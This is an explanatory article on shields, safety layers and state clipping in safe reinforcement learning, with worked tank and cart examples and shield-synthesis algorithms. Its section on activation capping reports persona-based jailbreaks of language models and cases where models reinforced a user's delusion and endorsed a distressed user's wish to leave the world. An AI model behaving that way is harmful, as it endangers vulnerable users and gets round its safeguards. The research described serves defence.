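# Shielding and state clipping in safe reinforcement learning: can bounds guarantee safety?

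## What shields, safety layers and state clipping are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn more. A safety layer is a component between the agent and its environment. It monitors one or more quantities, such as a distance or a temperature, and intervenes when one crosses its configured limits (the bounds) or is about to. A shield is a safety layer that allows or replaces the agent's actions according to a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. State clipping is a cruder method in which the layer overwrites a variable describing the environment with the nearest permitted value when that variable leaves its range.

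The idea behind shielding predates its use in reinforcement learning. In supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in 1987, a high-level controller disables certain actions of the controllers beneath it. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed shields for hardware designs too complex to verify. Earlier enforcement methods halted the system or delayed its actions, but these shields can do neither and must correct a wrong output immediately. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) traces the first shields for learning agents to a 2017 article by Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how a shield fits into the learning loop.

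### The learning loop

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. A heater keeps the water warm. Its energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody has worked out how, which is the reason to learn a controller instead of programming one.

Every second, the agent receives the state (the water level), picks an action (valve open or closed) and gets a reward, which is higher when the heater has used less energy. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent learns by changing its policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones counted a little less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is usually just below 1.

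The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by its states, actions, reward function, discount factor, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include any relevant history. For example, the tank's valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The water level does not show whether that time has passed, so the state must also include the number of seconds since the valve last changed in order to determine which actions are permissible.

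### Why a penalty in the reward is not enough

An agent that loses points each time the tank overflows can learn to prevent overflows, but only after causing some. It begins without the transition probabilities, so it has to try actions to find out what they do, and it learns nothing from a penalty until it has incurred it. It will probably have to flood the floor several times, because a single flood is weak evidence of which action caused it. Such failures are harmless in a simulator, but in a house, or with a drone over a street, they cause the harm that the penalty was meant to prevent.

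Longer training does not remove the problem, because the agent weighs the penalty against the reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point at its goal and loses 1 point if it falls off a ledge, with γ = 0.99. A risk-free detour of 20 steps is worth 0.99²⁰, about 0.82. A path of 10 steps along the ledge, with a 4% chance of a fall, is worth roughly 0.96 × 0.99¹⁰ − 0.04, about 0.83. An agent that has learned its task perfectly takes the ledge and falls on one trip in twenty-five. A penalty of 10 points would make it take the detour, but someone has to find a suitable penalty for every hazard, and the agent still falls early in training.

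Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a small grid world with slippery tiles next to lava, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Over five runs, the agents without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, where a patrolling adversary could catch the agents for a 1-point penalty, the unshielded agents never learned to avoid it effectively, and the number of catches rose steadily. The experiments tried only one size of penalty, so they don't show how a harsher one would have done. They also don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of continued exploration. Penalties do sometimes work. In a package-delivery grid described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the unshielded drone had collisions while learning,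 but it eventually learned to avoid a hostile second drone and earned about as much reward as the shielded one.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a hand-written reward can overlook a detail which the agent then exploits, and that even a policy trained on a correct reward can fail in states unlike those it met in training. They also give the argument for penalties, which is that the agent needs no model of its environment and learns about danger from experience. Where a mistake does no great damage, that is a real advantage. (A limit on average cost, the usual alternative to a penalty, still permits individual violations.)

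### Where a layer can intervene

In pre-shielding, or action masking, the safety layer gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. In the version that Pranger and Könighofer implement, the shield computes a risk for each action in each state, which is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield removes actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold. For example, when the tank holds 95 litres and the valve is closed, the shield removes "open", because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. Pre-shielding only works with learning algorithms that accept such a list.

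A layer can also act after the agent chooses, which is called post-shielding. The agent proposes an action, and the layer lets it through if it is safe and replaces it if it is not. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, a random safe action, or the next entry in a ranking that the agent supplies. Krasowski and colleagues treat projection as a separate method, in which the layer computes the safe action closest to the proposed one. Projection suits a steering angle but makes little sense for a valve with two positions. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it also works for an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

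State clipping happens later still, after the agent has acted and the environment has responded, so it cannot stop the action that drove a value out of range. The layer checks the resulting value x and replaces it with min(max(x, lower bound), upper bound).

The word "clipping" also covers operations on other parts of the loop, which have very different consequences. Assume an upper bound of 95 litres and a valve that can open part of the way:

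| Clipped variable | Example | Effect on the water |
|---|---|---|
| State | The simulator changes the level from 97 to 95 litres | Two litres vanish; a physical tank offers no such operation |
| Action | A command to open the valve by 80% becomes 50% | Less water flows in from then on |
| Observation | The gauge shows 97 and the agent receives 95 | None; the agent can no longer tell 95 from 97 |
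| Reward | A penalty of 50 points reaches the agent as 1 point | None directly; a flood now costs the agent no more than a small waste of energy |

Clipping an observation or a reward changes what the agent learns but cannot itself keep the water level in range. Clipping an action does affect the level, but a fixed range of actions does not depend on the state. A half-open valve is within the permitted range, for example, but will still flood a tank that is nearly full. Projection instead uses a set of safe actions that shrinks as the water level approaches a limit.

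### "Never" and "eventually"

Shields mostly enforce safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. In the formal definition Alshiekh and colleagues use, every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning after which no continuation can repair it. For example, "The level stays below 100 litres" is a safety property that a layer can check one moment at a time. "After each switch the valve keeps its setting for three seconds" is also a safety property, but the layer needs some memory to check it.

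"The drone eventually reaches its destination" is instead what computer scientists call a liveness property. No finite flight log can prove that the drone broke this rule, since it might still arrive later. With a 30-minute deadline, the rule becomes a safety property, because a log of the first 30 minutes is enough to show whether the drone broke it.

This difference affects when a shield should intervene. To enforce a "never" requirement, a shield can wait until the agent proposes an action after which the harm might become unavoidable. An "eventually" requirement has no such moment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that any intervention may be premature, because the agent might have reached the goal without help. A shield can still block actions that would make arrival impossible, such as draining the drone's battery halfway through the trip, but whether the drone then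 arrives depends on the agent.

In practice, the reward encodes the goal, and the shield enforces the prohibition. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this division with a miniature Pac-Man game. The reward is +100 for collecting the food and −1 otherwise. Avoiding the ghost is the safety property and is not part of the reward.

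A shield that only has to enforce prohibitions can satisfy them in useless ways. Bloem and colleagues consider a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road, with three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a phase before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that always shows red to both roads satisfies all three rules, but no car ever crosses. They therefore require a shield to be correct and to interfere as little as possible. A shield's permissiveness is how much of the agent's safe behaviour it leaves unchanged.

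### The chain from the hazard to the correction

Whether bounds can guarantee safety depends on several conditions that have to hold together. For the tank they run as follows.

1. There is a hazard, the harm as it exists in the world whether or not anything measures it. Here it is water on the floor, or a tank run dry.
2. A rule describes the hazard: the level stays above 0 and below 100 litres. A rule can cover less than the harm, and a leaking pipe breaks neither limit. In work on self-driving cars and robots, Krasowski and colleagues report, researchers often weaken the rule to "legal safety", under which an unavoidable collision that somebody else causes is no violation. The passenger is hurt all the same.
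3. The monitored quantity matches what the rule is about. The layer reads a gauge, and gauges stick. In the software of Pranger and Könighofer the user generally has to write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, and an error in that function has the same effect as a broken gauge. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the case of a vision system: a shield can keep the agent out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the camera software classifies an object correctly.
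4. The bound leaves enough room. The flood comes at 100 litres, yet the shield that Alshiekh and colleagues compute forbids opening the valve above 93. A bound of 98 for opening the valve would look cautious and would allow a flood within three seconds.
5. The model covers everything the environment can do. The figure of 93 rests on an inflow of at most 2 litres per second. If the water company raises the pressure and the inflow reaches 3, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring in 9 more.
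6. A correction exists and takes effect. The valve has to close when the layer orders it to. There must also be a safe action left to order; where none meets the risk threshold, the shield of Pranger and Könighofer falls back on the least risky actions available.

A correctness proof for a shield connects some of these conditions and assumes the rest. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves in ways their simplified model allows. The proof assumes that the rule and the reading are correct. An error in either can go unnoticed, because a layer counts violations using the same rule and reading that it uses to prevent them. If the gauge is stuck at 60 litres, for example, the log shows no violations even when water overflows onto the floor.

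## Overwriting the state when it leaves its range

State clipping applies this rule, the clamp, to a variable x:

x ← min(max(x, low), high)

With bounds of 0 and 10, if x is 10.3, the inner max keeps 10.3 and the outer min returns 10. If x is −0.2, the max returns 0 and the min leaves it there. A value of 6 passes through unchanged. For a state with several variables, the program applies the rule to each one separately. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018), a paper on learning with bounded actions, writes the two operations in the opposite order, as max(min(u, β), α). The results are the same unless someone mistakenly sets the low bound above the high one. Then the version with the outer min always returns the high bound and the version with the outer max always returns the low bound, and neither produces an error message.

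After the write, x is in range whatever the agent did. That is the entire proof, and it concerns only the variable x.

"State clipping" describes a practice, and no single standard algorithm seems to have that name. The nearest published use is in *Clipping in Neurocontrol by Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Fairbank, Prokhorov and Alonso, 2014), which simulates an agent in time steps and ends the run when it reaches a boundary. The last step usually carries the agent a little too far, so the method computes the fraction of the step at which the path crosses the boundary and stops the agent there. Suppose an agent on a floor is at (9.8, 5.0), its next step leads to (10.3, 6.0), and the boundary runs along x = 10. The clamp would move it to (10.0, 6.0), which is not on its path. The 2014 method finds that the agent crosses the boundary after 40% of the step and stops it at (10.0, 5.4). The method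 is meant to make learning accurate, not to keep the agent safe. Some algorithms learn from the derivatives of the environment model, and the overshoot can distort those derivatives badly enough to prevent learning, however short the time steps are.

In reinforcement learning software, "clipping" more often refers to actions. Gymnasium, a widely used library of simulated test environments, has a component that changes the action (5, −2, 0) to (1, −1, 0) before the environment receives it. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) justifies clipping actions by treating the clipping as part of the environment, so the agent learns in a slightly different environment.

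### What a program can overwrite

A program can overwrite any value it stores, so a simulator can overwrite the entire state of its simulated world. For example, Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, clips the car's position to between −1.2 and 0.6 and its velocity to between −0.07 and 0.07 at every step.

Controllers on real machines also store state. A motor controller often adds up its past errors, so that a small but persistent error eventually produces a strong correction. If the motor is already at full power, the sum keeps growing without any effect, and the motor later overshoots while the controller brings the sum back down. Engineers call this windup. Synapticon's *Anti-Windup Control*, part of the manual for a line of motor controllers, describes a remedy that subtracts the latest addition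 whenever the sum reaches its limit. This is similar to the clamp, but it stores a different value. With a limit of 10, a sum of 9.8 and an addition of 0.5, the clamp would store 10, while Synapticon's rule goes back to 9.8. Both overwrites affect the motor's next command, which depends on the stored sum.

A program can also clip setpoints, the target values that a controller works towards. Limiting a boiler's target to 60 °C changes the target immediately, but water already at 80 °C still takes time to cool. The last part of this section covers another kind of stored value, the activations of a neural network, which are the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

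No program stores a physical state such as the water level in the tank, so a safety layer can change it only through actions.

### A cart at the end of its track

Suppose a cart on a 10 m track is at 9.8 m, moving towards the end at 1 m/s, and the simulator advances in steps of 0.5 s. The new position is 9.8 + 1 × 0.5 = 10.3 m, so the clamp sets it to 10 m. The velocity is well within its own bounds, so it stays at 1 m/s. In the next step the simulator computes 10.5 m, and the clamp sets the position to 10 m again. This repeats at every step until something else changes the velocity. A real cart would have hit the end of the track after 0.2 s, at 1 m/s.

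The clipped state is also inconsistent, because it gives a stationary cart a velocity of 1 m/s. If the agent keeps pushing, the inconsistency grows, which is windup again, this time in the simulated physics. With an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the stored velocity reaches 3 m/s after 4 s while the position remains 10.0 m. If the agent then pushes equally hard the other way, the cart stays at 10.0 m for another 6 s, until the velocity falls to zero.

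Clipping one variable can produce a physically impossible state when another variable depends on it. Take a pendulum with a 1 m rod whose weight hangs 0.8 m to the side of the pivot and 0.6 m below it. If a program clips the sideways distance to 0.7 m and leaves the height unchanged, the rod becomes 0.92 m long. The simulator will continue from this state, even though no real pendulum could be in it.

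For the cart, the fix is to overwrite the velocity as well. In Mountain Car, the simulator sets the velocity to zero when the car hits a wall. In an ordinary run the car can only hit the left wall, because the run ends once the car reaches 0.5, and at no more than 0.07 per step it cannot get from below 0.5 to the right wall at 0.6. A car at rest against a wall is a consistent state, but setting the velocity to zero only models the crash correctly and does not prevent it.

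Clipping an observation, as with the tank's gauge, hides how far a value has gone and can also corrupt whatever the controller calculates from the readings. Suppose an engineer limits the real cart's position reading to 9.5 m. Beyond that point, a controller that calculates speed from successive readings gets (9.5 − 9.5) / 0.5 = 0 and treats the cart as stationary just before it hits the end. An alarm set to go off above 9.5 m never does if it receives the clipped reading. Alarms and logs therefore need the raw value. When the state itself is clipped, the log should also record how often clipping occurred and how far the value was out of range, because the clipped values alone show no violations by the simulated cart.

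### Ending the run, resetting, or handing over

Clipping is one of several responses to a value that leaves its range. For the cart they compare as follows.

| Response | Simulated cart | Physical cart |
|---|---|---|
| Clip the position | Stays at 10.0 m with a velocity of 1 m/s | Hits the end |
| End the run | Stops existing; the log can keep the value 10.3 | Hits the end while nobody is recording |
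| Reset | Returns to the start with a velocity of zero | Hits the end; someone has to bring it back |
| Hand over to a backup controller | Brakes | Brakes, and stops in time if the controller took over early enough |

Gymnasium's Cart Pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, ends the run when the pole leans more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The agent earns 1 point per step, so it misses out on later points if the run ends early. This gives it a reason to avoid the limits, which clipping does not. But this incentive depends on the sign of the reward. In Mountain Car, the agent loses 1 point per step. If the run ended at the left wall, the agent would learn to crash into it, because crashing after 10 steps would score −10 points, while reaching the flag after 100 steps would score −100.

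A reset overwrites every variable with values the designer knows are compatible. In Mountain Car, it places the car at a random position between −0.6 and −0.4 with zero velocity. This avoids the inconsistent states that clipping produces, but loses all progress on the task. Resetting a physical machine requires a person or a second policy that can return it to its starting state, and neither can undo damage. Resets are also of little use after training, since a delivery robot halfway down a staircase cannot start again from the top.

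Handing over to a backup controller is the only response in the table that works through actions, so it is the only one that can keep the physical cart from hitting the end. A backup controller is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the agent's action is unacceptable. It has to take over while the cart is still at least its stopping distance from the limit. With 0.2 m left at 1 m/s, the cart needs a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² to stop in time, so a handover at that point is too late if the brakes can't deliver that.

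### Clamps on a physical robot

Clipping is still useful on real robots, where it applies to commands. unilabsim's *Hardware Safety Layers*, part of the documentation of a project for training robot policies in simulation, describes which checks belong between a learned policy and the motor driver. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint. The safety layer runs on the robot's own computer, separately from the training code.

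1. A schema check rejects commands of the wrong type or length, and any that contain infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as 0/0). A clamp alone is not enough here, because in NumPy, the numerical library behind Gymnasium's action clamp, clipping NaN returns NaN.
2. A range clamp keeps each joint target within configured limits.
3. A Δ clamp (delta clamp) limits how much a command may differ from the one before, or rejects it.
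4. A rate limit restricts how fast the target may move. It comes after the range clamp.
5. A watchdog, a timer that every fresh command restarts, makes the controller hold the last safe target or enter a safe state when no new command arrives in time.
6. A pose monitor reports a fault when the robot tilts too far forwards or sideways.
7. An operator's stop button cuts the torque to the motors immediately, whatever state the robot is in.

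The configuration file that unilabsim generates for the G1, a humanoid robot, multiplies the policy's output by 2.0 and adds a default angle for each joint. If the output is 0.9 and the default angle is 0.3 radians, the target is 2.1 radians. If the joint's upper limit is 1.5, the range clamp reduces the target to 1.5. The rate limit is applied last, so if the previous target was 0.5 and the limit allows a change of 0.1 per step, the motor receives 0.6. This order matters when a joint starts outside its limits, for example because somebody has bent the robot's arm by hand. The joint then returns gradually, whereas applying the range clamp last would make it jump back at once.

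All of the clamps act on targets, so the joint itself can still leave its range if the motor overshoots or someone pushes the robot. The fallback actions also carry risks, because what counts as a safe state depends on the machine and what it is doing. A robotic arm on a table can usually hold its last target without harm, but a walking robot will probably fall over if it freezes in mid-stride or its motors lose torque.

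unilabsim recommends testing the layer before connecting it to the motors, by injecting a NaN, injecting a target outside the joint limits, and cutting off the policy's commands in the middle of a run. These tests can show that the layer catches malformed commands. They say little about well-formed ones. A robot can walk off a ledge with every joint in range, every movement slow enough and every command on time. The documentation is also a specification rather than evidence from the field: the project supplies a simulated prototype and leaves the production safety loop to whoever builds the robot.

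Simulators often contain similar clamps. In the popular physics simulator MuJoCo, *MjActuator.cs* has a switch that controls whether each motor's input is automatically limited to its range. mjlab, a robot-learning library, offers a simulated motor whose internal controller has anti-windup and a rate limit. A policy can come to depend on the clamps it trained with, so the settings on the hardware should match those in the simulator. For this reason, unilabsim advises hardware developers to load the generated configuration file instead of copying joint limits by hand.

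### Activation capping in language models

Researchers have recently applied clipping to the internal state of language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the layers of the network successively update a long list of numbers called the residual stream. For any fixed direction v in the space of these numbers, one can monitor a single number, the projection ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how far the current activations h extend along v.

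Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in a chatbot's activations that shows whether it is still behaving as the helpful assistant its developers trained. They instructed three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each role. They averaged the activations over the answers that a second language model judged fully in character, and separately over answers the models gave as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for the roles, so a high projection onto it means the model is close to its usual persona.

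In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the projection stayed near the assistant end while the models helped with code or edited text, but fell when users confided emotional distress or pressed the models about their own consciousness. Lower projections correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with more harmful answers to later requests. Distance from the assistant is not the same as harm, though, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, which lies about as far out.

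The method that Lu and colleagues call activation capping puts a lower limit τ on the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 5 and the projection is 3. The minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the formula adds 2v to the activations, and the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The formula works like the clamp rule with only a lower bound, applied along v, and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The vector v must have length 1, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies. If v had length 2, the same correction would raise the projection from 3 to 11.

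To choose τ, the researchers recorded 912,000 projections from the role-play and default answers and tried four percentiles as the limit. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving abilities, and they report that it is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. A limit that close to the average probably takes effect fairly often in harmless conversations too, although Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, describes the method as a light touch that leaves most behaviour unchanged.

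Capping one layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The clamp kept firing on the cart because it left the rest of the state unchanged. A cap on one layer plausibly has the same problem, since later layers can use the rest of the state to compute the unwanted value again.

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get harmful answers by assigning the model a persona willing to give them. Without intervention, they succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its own summary of the work. Even a 60% reduction would only lower a 65% success rate to about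 26%. The researchers also appear to have chosen the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, which tends to overstate the benefit.

They then replayed several conversations with the same user messages and the cap switched on. In one, Qwen's original replies had encouraged a user who believed they were awakening the model's consciousness and whose family was worried. With the cap, its replies hedged and did not reinforce the belief. In another, Llama's original replies had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped replies acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are a few selected cases with simulated users.

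Lu and colleagues claim that capping can stabilise a model's persona and reduce the harm from drift. They do not claim that the capped answers are the best way to respond to someone at risk. They think a single linear direction probably captures only part of the assistant persona, and they tested no frontier models and no models that reason at length before answering. They call using the method in a commercial product an open challenge. The formula guarantees only that the projection is at least τ immediately after the write, and the evidence for the effect on the text comes from experiments.

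Overwriting activations can also cause a problem similar to the cart's inconsistent state. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which discusses the related technique of adding a fixed vector to the activations, warns that strong or repeated changes can push them away from anything the model normally produces, making the text repetitive and less fluent. One of its remedies is a clamp with both a minimum and a maximum, which keeps the correction from going too far.

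The threshold also depends on the conditions under which it was measured. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction for Qwen in 31 languages, using machine translations that no native speaker had checked. The direction they found for Spanish was close to the English one, with a cosine similarity of 0.911 (1 means identical), but the similarity for Swahili was only 0.378. The model's average default, unprompted state was above the English threshold only in English. In the other 30 languages, the cap would alter that state, and the correction would tend to be largest for the languages with the least text on the web. They did not run the cap in those languages, so its effect on the answers there is unknown.

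## Shields that rule out every modelled violation

A safety layer cannot overwrite the water level of a real tank, so it has to choose the right valve settings early enough to keep the level safe. If a finite model describes the tank, an algorithm can compute how early that is. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction.

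### Why closing the valve at 99 litres is too late

The level in the 100-litre tank rises by 0 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre per second while the valve is closed. The valve has to keep each new setting for three seconds.

An engineer might write a rule that closes the valve at 99 litres. If the agent opens the valve at 97 litres, with full inflow and no outflow, the level reaches 99 after one second and the rule requires the valve to close. But the valve has to stay open for another two seconds, and a second later the tank would have to hold 101 litres.

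Lowering the threshold to 94, for opening as well as closing, would prevent the flood. The agent could open the valve at 93 litres at most, so the level would reach at most 93 + 3 × 2 = 99 litres. However, this rule would close a valve that has been open for a minute and could safely stay open up to 97 litres. A more permissive rule has to depend on how long the valve has been open as well as the level. Shield synthesis finds such a rule automatically.

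### Turning the rule and the model into a game

The first step is to turn the safety rule into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the water level and the valve command each second and changes state accordingly. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in linear temporal logic, a language for formulas about sequences of events, and existing algorithms translate such formulas into automata. For example, this part of the rule covers closing the valve:

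G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. To check this and the matching rule for opening, an automaton needs six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has kept that setting for one second, two seconds, or at least three. The automaton moves to an error state if a command switches the valve too early or if the level reaches 0 or 100 litres.

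The abstraction is a second automaton, which describes how the level can change. In whole litres, a level of 50 can be followed by 50, 51 or 52 if the valve is open, and by 50 or 49 if it is closed. The abstraction has to be conservative, meaning that it must allow everything the real tank can do but may allow more. It can leave out the heater, because the heater does not affect the rule. A designer can therefore compute a shield for this tank before anyone knows how its energy use depends on the level.

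The algorithm then combines the two automata into a game. Each state of the game contains the level and the time since the valve last changed. One player chooses the valve commands, and the other, representing the environment, chooses any change in level that the abstraction allows. This is a safety game because the valve player wins if the game never reaches the error state. For the tank, the game has 602 states, which is consistent with 100 levels times six valve states, plus the error state and one state for behaviour outside the abstraction.

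Treating the environment as an opponent makes the result hold for every pattern of inflow and outflow within the limits, even unlikely ones, although real water users are not trying to flood the tank.

### Working backwards from the violation

The algorithm starts with the states that break the rule and searches backwards for dangerous states, from which the environment can force a violation. A state is dangerous if, for every action the agent can take, the environment can respond in a way that leads to a violation or to another dangerous state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone in a cell next to a building. The drone can fly north or east, but the wind can push it into the building either way, so the cell is dangerous.

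```
dangerous ← states that break the rule
repeat
    new ← states s outside dangerous where,
          for every action a, some response e leads into dangerous
    dangerous ← dangerous ∪ new
until new is empty

invariant ← all states outside dangerous
for each state s in invariant:
    allowed(s) ← actions a where,
                 for every response e, the next state is in invariant
```

The loop must end, because there are finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one. The final set is a fixpoint, meaning another round would leave it unchanged. A version that follows the transitions backwards from each newly added state takes time proportional to the size of the game.

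For the tank, working in whole litres, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Dangerous with the valve locked open | Dangerous with the valve locked closed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 litres (overflow) | 0 litres (dry) |
| 1 | 98 litres or more, at least 1 second left | 1 litre, at least 1 second left |
| 2 | 96 litres or more, 2 seconds left | 2 litres or less, 2 seconds left |
| 3 | Nothing new | Nothing new |

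Round 3 finds no more unsafe states because the agent has a safe action in every remaining state. For example, at 94 litres with a valve that has been closed for a while, opening the valve could raise the level to 96 with two seconds left on the lock, which is dangerous. But the agent can leave the valve closed, so the state is safe and the shield only has to block opening it.

The remaining states form the invariant set, or winning region. From every state in this set, some available action keeps the system inside it. The level must be at most 95 litres after one second of full inflow, so the agent may open the valve only at 93 litres or less. The level must be at least 3 litres after one second of full outflow, so the agent may close the valve only at 4 litres or more. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two limits for their shield. By the same calculation, a valve that is free to move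 must close at 98 litres if it is open and open at 1 litre if it is closed.

The computer does all of this before training begins. While the agent acts, the shield only has to track the current state of the game and look up the allowed actions. A shield that replaces actions picks its replacements from these allowed actions.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The correctness theorem guarantees that every sequence of states and actions the environment, agent and shield can produce together satisfies the rule, and that the shield leaves the agent at least one action at every step. The proof assumes that the run starts in the invariant set, so the theorem does not cover a tank that starts at 98 litres with the valve locked open. Every state in the set has an allowed action, because otherwise the algorithm would have marked it as dangerous. Every allowed action keeps the run in the set whatever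 the environment does, and no state in the set breaks the rule. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses actions, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training, even for an agent that acts at random.

By the minimal-interference theorem, the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove. The proof constructs this environment by assigning equal probability to every next state that the abstraction allows.

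Interference is therefore minimal for the given abstraction, but it may be more than the real environment requires. Suppose the inflow at a particular house never exceeds 1.5 litres per second. Opening the valve at 94 litres would then lead to 98.5 at most, but the shield still blocks it, because the abstraction allows 2 litres per second. The shield also ignores how likely an outcome is. It blocks opening at 94 even if three seconds of full inflow without any outflow happen once in a century. (Probabilistic shields, which accept a small risk, are less strict.)

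A designer can widen the guarantee by loosening the abstraction. If the abstraction allows an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the limit for opening falls from 93 to 90 litres, since 90 + 3 × 3 = 99. The agent loses three litres of usable range, but the proof then also covers a moderate rise in water pressure.

Both theorems assume that the environment conforms to the abstraction, and the construction of the game contains this assumption explicitly. Let Q be the states of the rule automaton and F those in which the rule still holds. Let Q_M be the states of the abstraction and F_M those in which the environment has so far behaved as modelled. The safe states of the game are then

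(F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M ∖ F_M))

The term Q × (Q_M ∖ F_M) contains all states in which the environment has left the abstraction. These states count as wins for the shield whether or not the rule still holds, and Alshiekh and colleagues merge them into a single "paradise" state. Without this convention, the environment could win every game by doing something the abstraction rules out, so every state would be dangerous and no shield would exist.

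Every action counts as safe in the paradise state, so a shield built exactly this way blocks nothing once the game gets there. For example, if the pressure rises and the level jumps from 90 to 93 litres in one second, the game moves to the paradise state, and the shield would then let the agent keep the valve open at 98 litres. A real installation therefore needs a separate response to such a jump, such as an alarm and a handover to a backup controller. Even an immediate alarm can come too late. If the pressure rises just as the agent opens the valve at 93 litres, the error can be seen in the next reading, 96 litres, but the valve is locked open for two more seconds and the tank overflows.

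Other tools let the user decide how to treat such cases. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that by default reports an error if a simulation leaves the modelled range while the tool is computing the shield. The user can instead declare everything outside the range safe or unsafe. In the paper's main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing by hitting it. If leaving the range counts as unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast. If it counts as safe, the shield allows more hits, but the proof does not cover a ball that has left the range.

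### Experiments with absolute shields

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings on an ordinary desktop computer.

| Setting | What the shield enforces | Time to compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grid worlds | No crash into walls or a moving opponent; in one grid, no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s and 0.6 s | Only unshielded agents had negative rewards; shielded agents tended to learn faster |
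| Car driving round a block | No crash into a wall | 2 s | No crashes; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Surface before the oxygen runs out; do not surface without divers while there is enough oxygen | Not given | No violations; same game score as without a shield |
| Water tank | No overflow, no dry tank, three seconds per valve setting | Under 1 s | Same final policy as without a shield, learned much sooner |

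The absence of violations follows from the theorem when the abstraction fits the simulator, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was exact. It confirms that the software works, but it is little evidence about environments that are harder to model. The learning results are more informative because they don't follow from the theorems. In the grid with the bombs, an unshielded agent trained with a large penalty for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, while the shielded agent did.

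The car example shows that a coarse abstraction can be useful. The agent receives the car's position and heading, while the shield's only input is which sides have a wall less than 60 pixels away. The car moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees, so its tightest circle takes 48 steps and has a radius of about 23 pixels. A car heading straight for a wall can therefore turn away well within 60 pixels.

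In *Seaquest*, the agent received only images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers from the simulator's internal state, so its readings were always correct. On a real submarine, they would come from sensors, which can fail, as the tank's gauge can. The experiment shows that a shield can supervise an agent without access to its inner workings, but it did not test whether a shield could work from the same images.

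Later work on Atari games also depended on the simulator. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, dropped the abstraction and had the shield search a limited number of steps ahead in the game's emulator. They first checked the best available agents against a list of safety properties and found that the agents reliably satisfied very few. The shield made all the agents safer on several properties. But a limited search can't rule out violations beyond its horizon, and nobody can run the physical world ahead as they can an emulator.

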